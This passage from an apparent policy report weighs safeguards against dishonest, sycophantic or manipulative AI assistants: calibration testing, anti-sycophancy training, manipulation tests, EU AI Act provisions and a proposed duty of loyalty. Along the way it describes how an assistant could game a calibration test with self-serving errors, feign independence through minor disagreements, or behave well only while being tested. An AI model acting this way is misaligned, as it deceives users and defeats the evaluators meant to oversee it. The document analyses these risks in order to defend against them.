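Well-calibrated statements of confidence would counter the confidence heuristic. Developers can test calibration by checking, for example, whether about 90% of the answers an assistant calls 90% certain are correct. The evidence that this helps users is mixed. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, honest wording improved users' judgement of the model but not their own answers. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure worked no better than showing explanations alone.

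A company whose assistant admits doubt may also lose customers to a more confident rival. A dishonest assistant can pass an overall calibration test. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 900 of them are right. It looks perfectly calibrated even if all 100 errors are recommendations of its owner's products. Testers need to check calibration separately for answers in which the company has an interest.

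Training that rewards corrections instead of agreement would stop an assistant from exploiting people's tendency to mistake agreement for accuracy. Researchers understand the cause of sycophancy fairly well, but they have less evidence that removing it leads users to better decisions, and removing it may make assistants colder. A dishonest assistant could also disagree about small things, which may make its agreement about something important more persuasive, because affirmation sways people more when they see the advisor as objective.

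Developers can test models for manipulation before release. King reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro this way. The company has published the materials so that others can repeat its studies with human participants. It has also added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules to identify models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways.

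Such tests require a lot of money and time, since the published research needed over 10,000 participants. The company warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. A business can also give the model new instructions or train it further after its release. A misaligned model that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended.

Published rules on manipulation and paid placement would give outsiders a standard for judging an assistant. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that companies have no standard way to disclose conflicts of interest affecting their AI agents (assistants that can carry out tasks such as shopping). One of its examples is Amazon's shopping agent, which recommends products using the customer's shopping history. Customers don't learn how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives or whether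 advertising affects its recommendations.

A rule that only requires labels on paid recommendations would miss much of the problem, because the chatbots in the e-book experiment also talked down the unsponsored books. A useful rule would also forbid letting payment affect how an assistant describes unsponsored products.

Consumer Reports' *Duty of Loyalty*, a principle for AI financial products, requires the consumer's financial interests to be the product's main objective. It also expects companies to measure users' financial well-being regularly. Financial well-being is a better test than user ratings, which an assistant can raise through flattery, but problems may take years to appear. Outside checks would still be necessary because a company could choose a measure that makes it look good or ignore its own rules.

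### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. *Prohibited AI Practices*, an independent guide, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has demanding conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the AI must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. A second ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic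 situation, such as a therapy chatbot that pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

The law can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it could in principle cover a misaligned assistant. However, the Commission's guidelines exempt incidental effects if the company took appropriate precautions. They also exempt misleading information that a model has made up, provided the company warned users that this could happen.

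A dishonest advisor could avoid the ban by keeping the harm small. The few pence at stake in the fund experiment would hardly count as significant harm, though poor pension advice to thousands of people might, since the guidelines consider scale and cumulative effects. The guidelines also allow persuasion that is transparent and factually accurate, so an assistant that disclosed its purpose and gave only true facts in favour of one product might be legal. A comparison group, as in the fund experiment, would make it easier to prove that a chatbot changed people's decisions, but the company may be the only one with the necessary data.

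### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of AI. As published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output.

Article 14 does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it from 2 August 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products covered by EU safety law. The regulation also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

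Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 requires companies to make awareness of automation bias possible, not to reduce the bias. It also places this duty on the system's provider, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. Enforcement would be difficult because showing that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing the correct decision. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research and hold both the provider and the organisation using the system responsible.

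Awareness of automation bias may not protect people much on its own. In the Pakistani trial, doctors who received recommendations with errors did worse despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, however, so it can't show whether the training helped. Article 14 is meant for people overseeing high-risk systems, so it usually wouldn't help someone asking a general chatbot whether to change careers. A company with a dishonest assistant could also comply by warning staff about automation bias and leaving the assistant as persuasive as before.

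### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and some other advisors have a legal duty to put their clients' interests before their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues want to place a similar duty on companies that develop or deploy AI agents. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and could not let it favour their own products or partners in ways that seriously disadvantaged the user. They could use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before an agent took certain high-stakes actions.

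The main advantage of a legal duty is that users would not have to detect and correct for bias themselves. This fits Sah and Loewenstein's finding that disclosure rules can lead advisors to avoid conflicts of interest. But nobody has tested whether a legal duty would improve AI advice.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) gives another argument for the duty. It argues that a company has a conflict of interest when it tries to make money by training an assistant to keep users engaged, even if no one is harmed. It recommends protecting decisions that affect users from commercial pressure. This would address one source of sycophancy, but even a company that is loyal to its users can unintentionally train a model to pursue the wrong aim.

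Earlier proposals of this kind have not become law. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that an attempt to impose similar duties on digital platforms failed because users don't delegate decisions to platforms as they do to professional advisors. Companies now market AI systems as advisors and therapists, which makes the comparison with professionals more plausible. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would forbid agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense, but in August 2026 it was still a discussion draft.

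Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty only when an agent acts on a user's behalf, starting in fields such as health care and finance. A company might avoid it by having its assistant recommend a product and leaving the user to buy it. Breaches would also be hard to see and often cost each person little, so few users would sue. Enforcement would again depend on outsiders who could test the assistant.

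### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence shows that they improve people's decisions, not by how much protection they might eventually give.

| Rank | Measure | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feedback and relevant spot checks | Experiments with human and AI advisors | An advisor can stay honest until the stakes are high |
| 2 | Forced pauses | Experiments with mixed results | Little evidence against persuasive conversation |
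| 3 | Rewards for accuracy | Three experiments with wrong AI advice | Possible loss of good advice |
| 4 | Second opinions | An experiment with human peers and many studies of AI errors | Shared bias, or too much distrust |
| 5 | Calibrated confidence | Experiments with mixed results | A dishonest advisor can misstate its confidence |
| 6 | Training against sycophancy | Good evidence about the cause | Little evidence about users' decisions |
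| 7 | Manipulation tests and published rules | Tests can measure persuasion | Unknown effect on everyday advice |
| 8 | Article 5 and a duty of loyalty | Legal and economic reasoning | No test of their effect on AI advice |
| 9 | Awareness under Article 14 | Indirect evidence from trained doctors | Knowing about a bias may not prevent it |

In one large experiment, telling people in detail about a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence, but no comparable experiment has tested this with purchases or investments. On this evidence, such disclosure would rank near second opinions as a safeguard.

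Forced pauses rank above rewards because Buçinca and colleagues tested pauses with both right and wrong advice. The AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was nearly always wrong, so any measure that made people consult it less would have looked beneficial. An experiment that paid people for accuracy while giving them mostly good advice could reverse this ranking.
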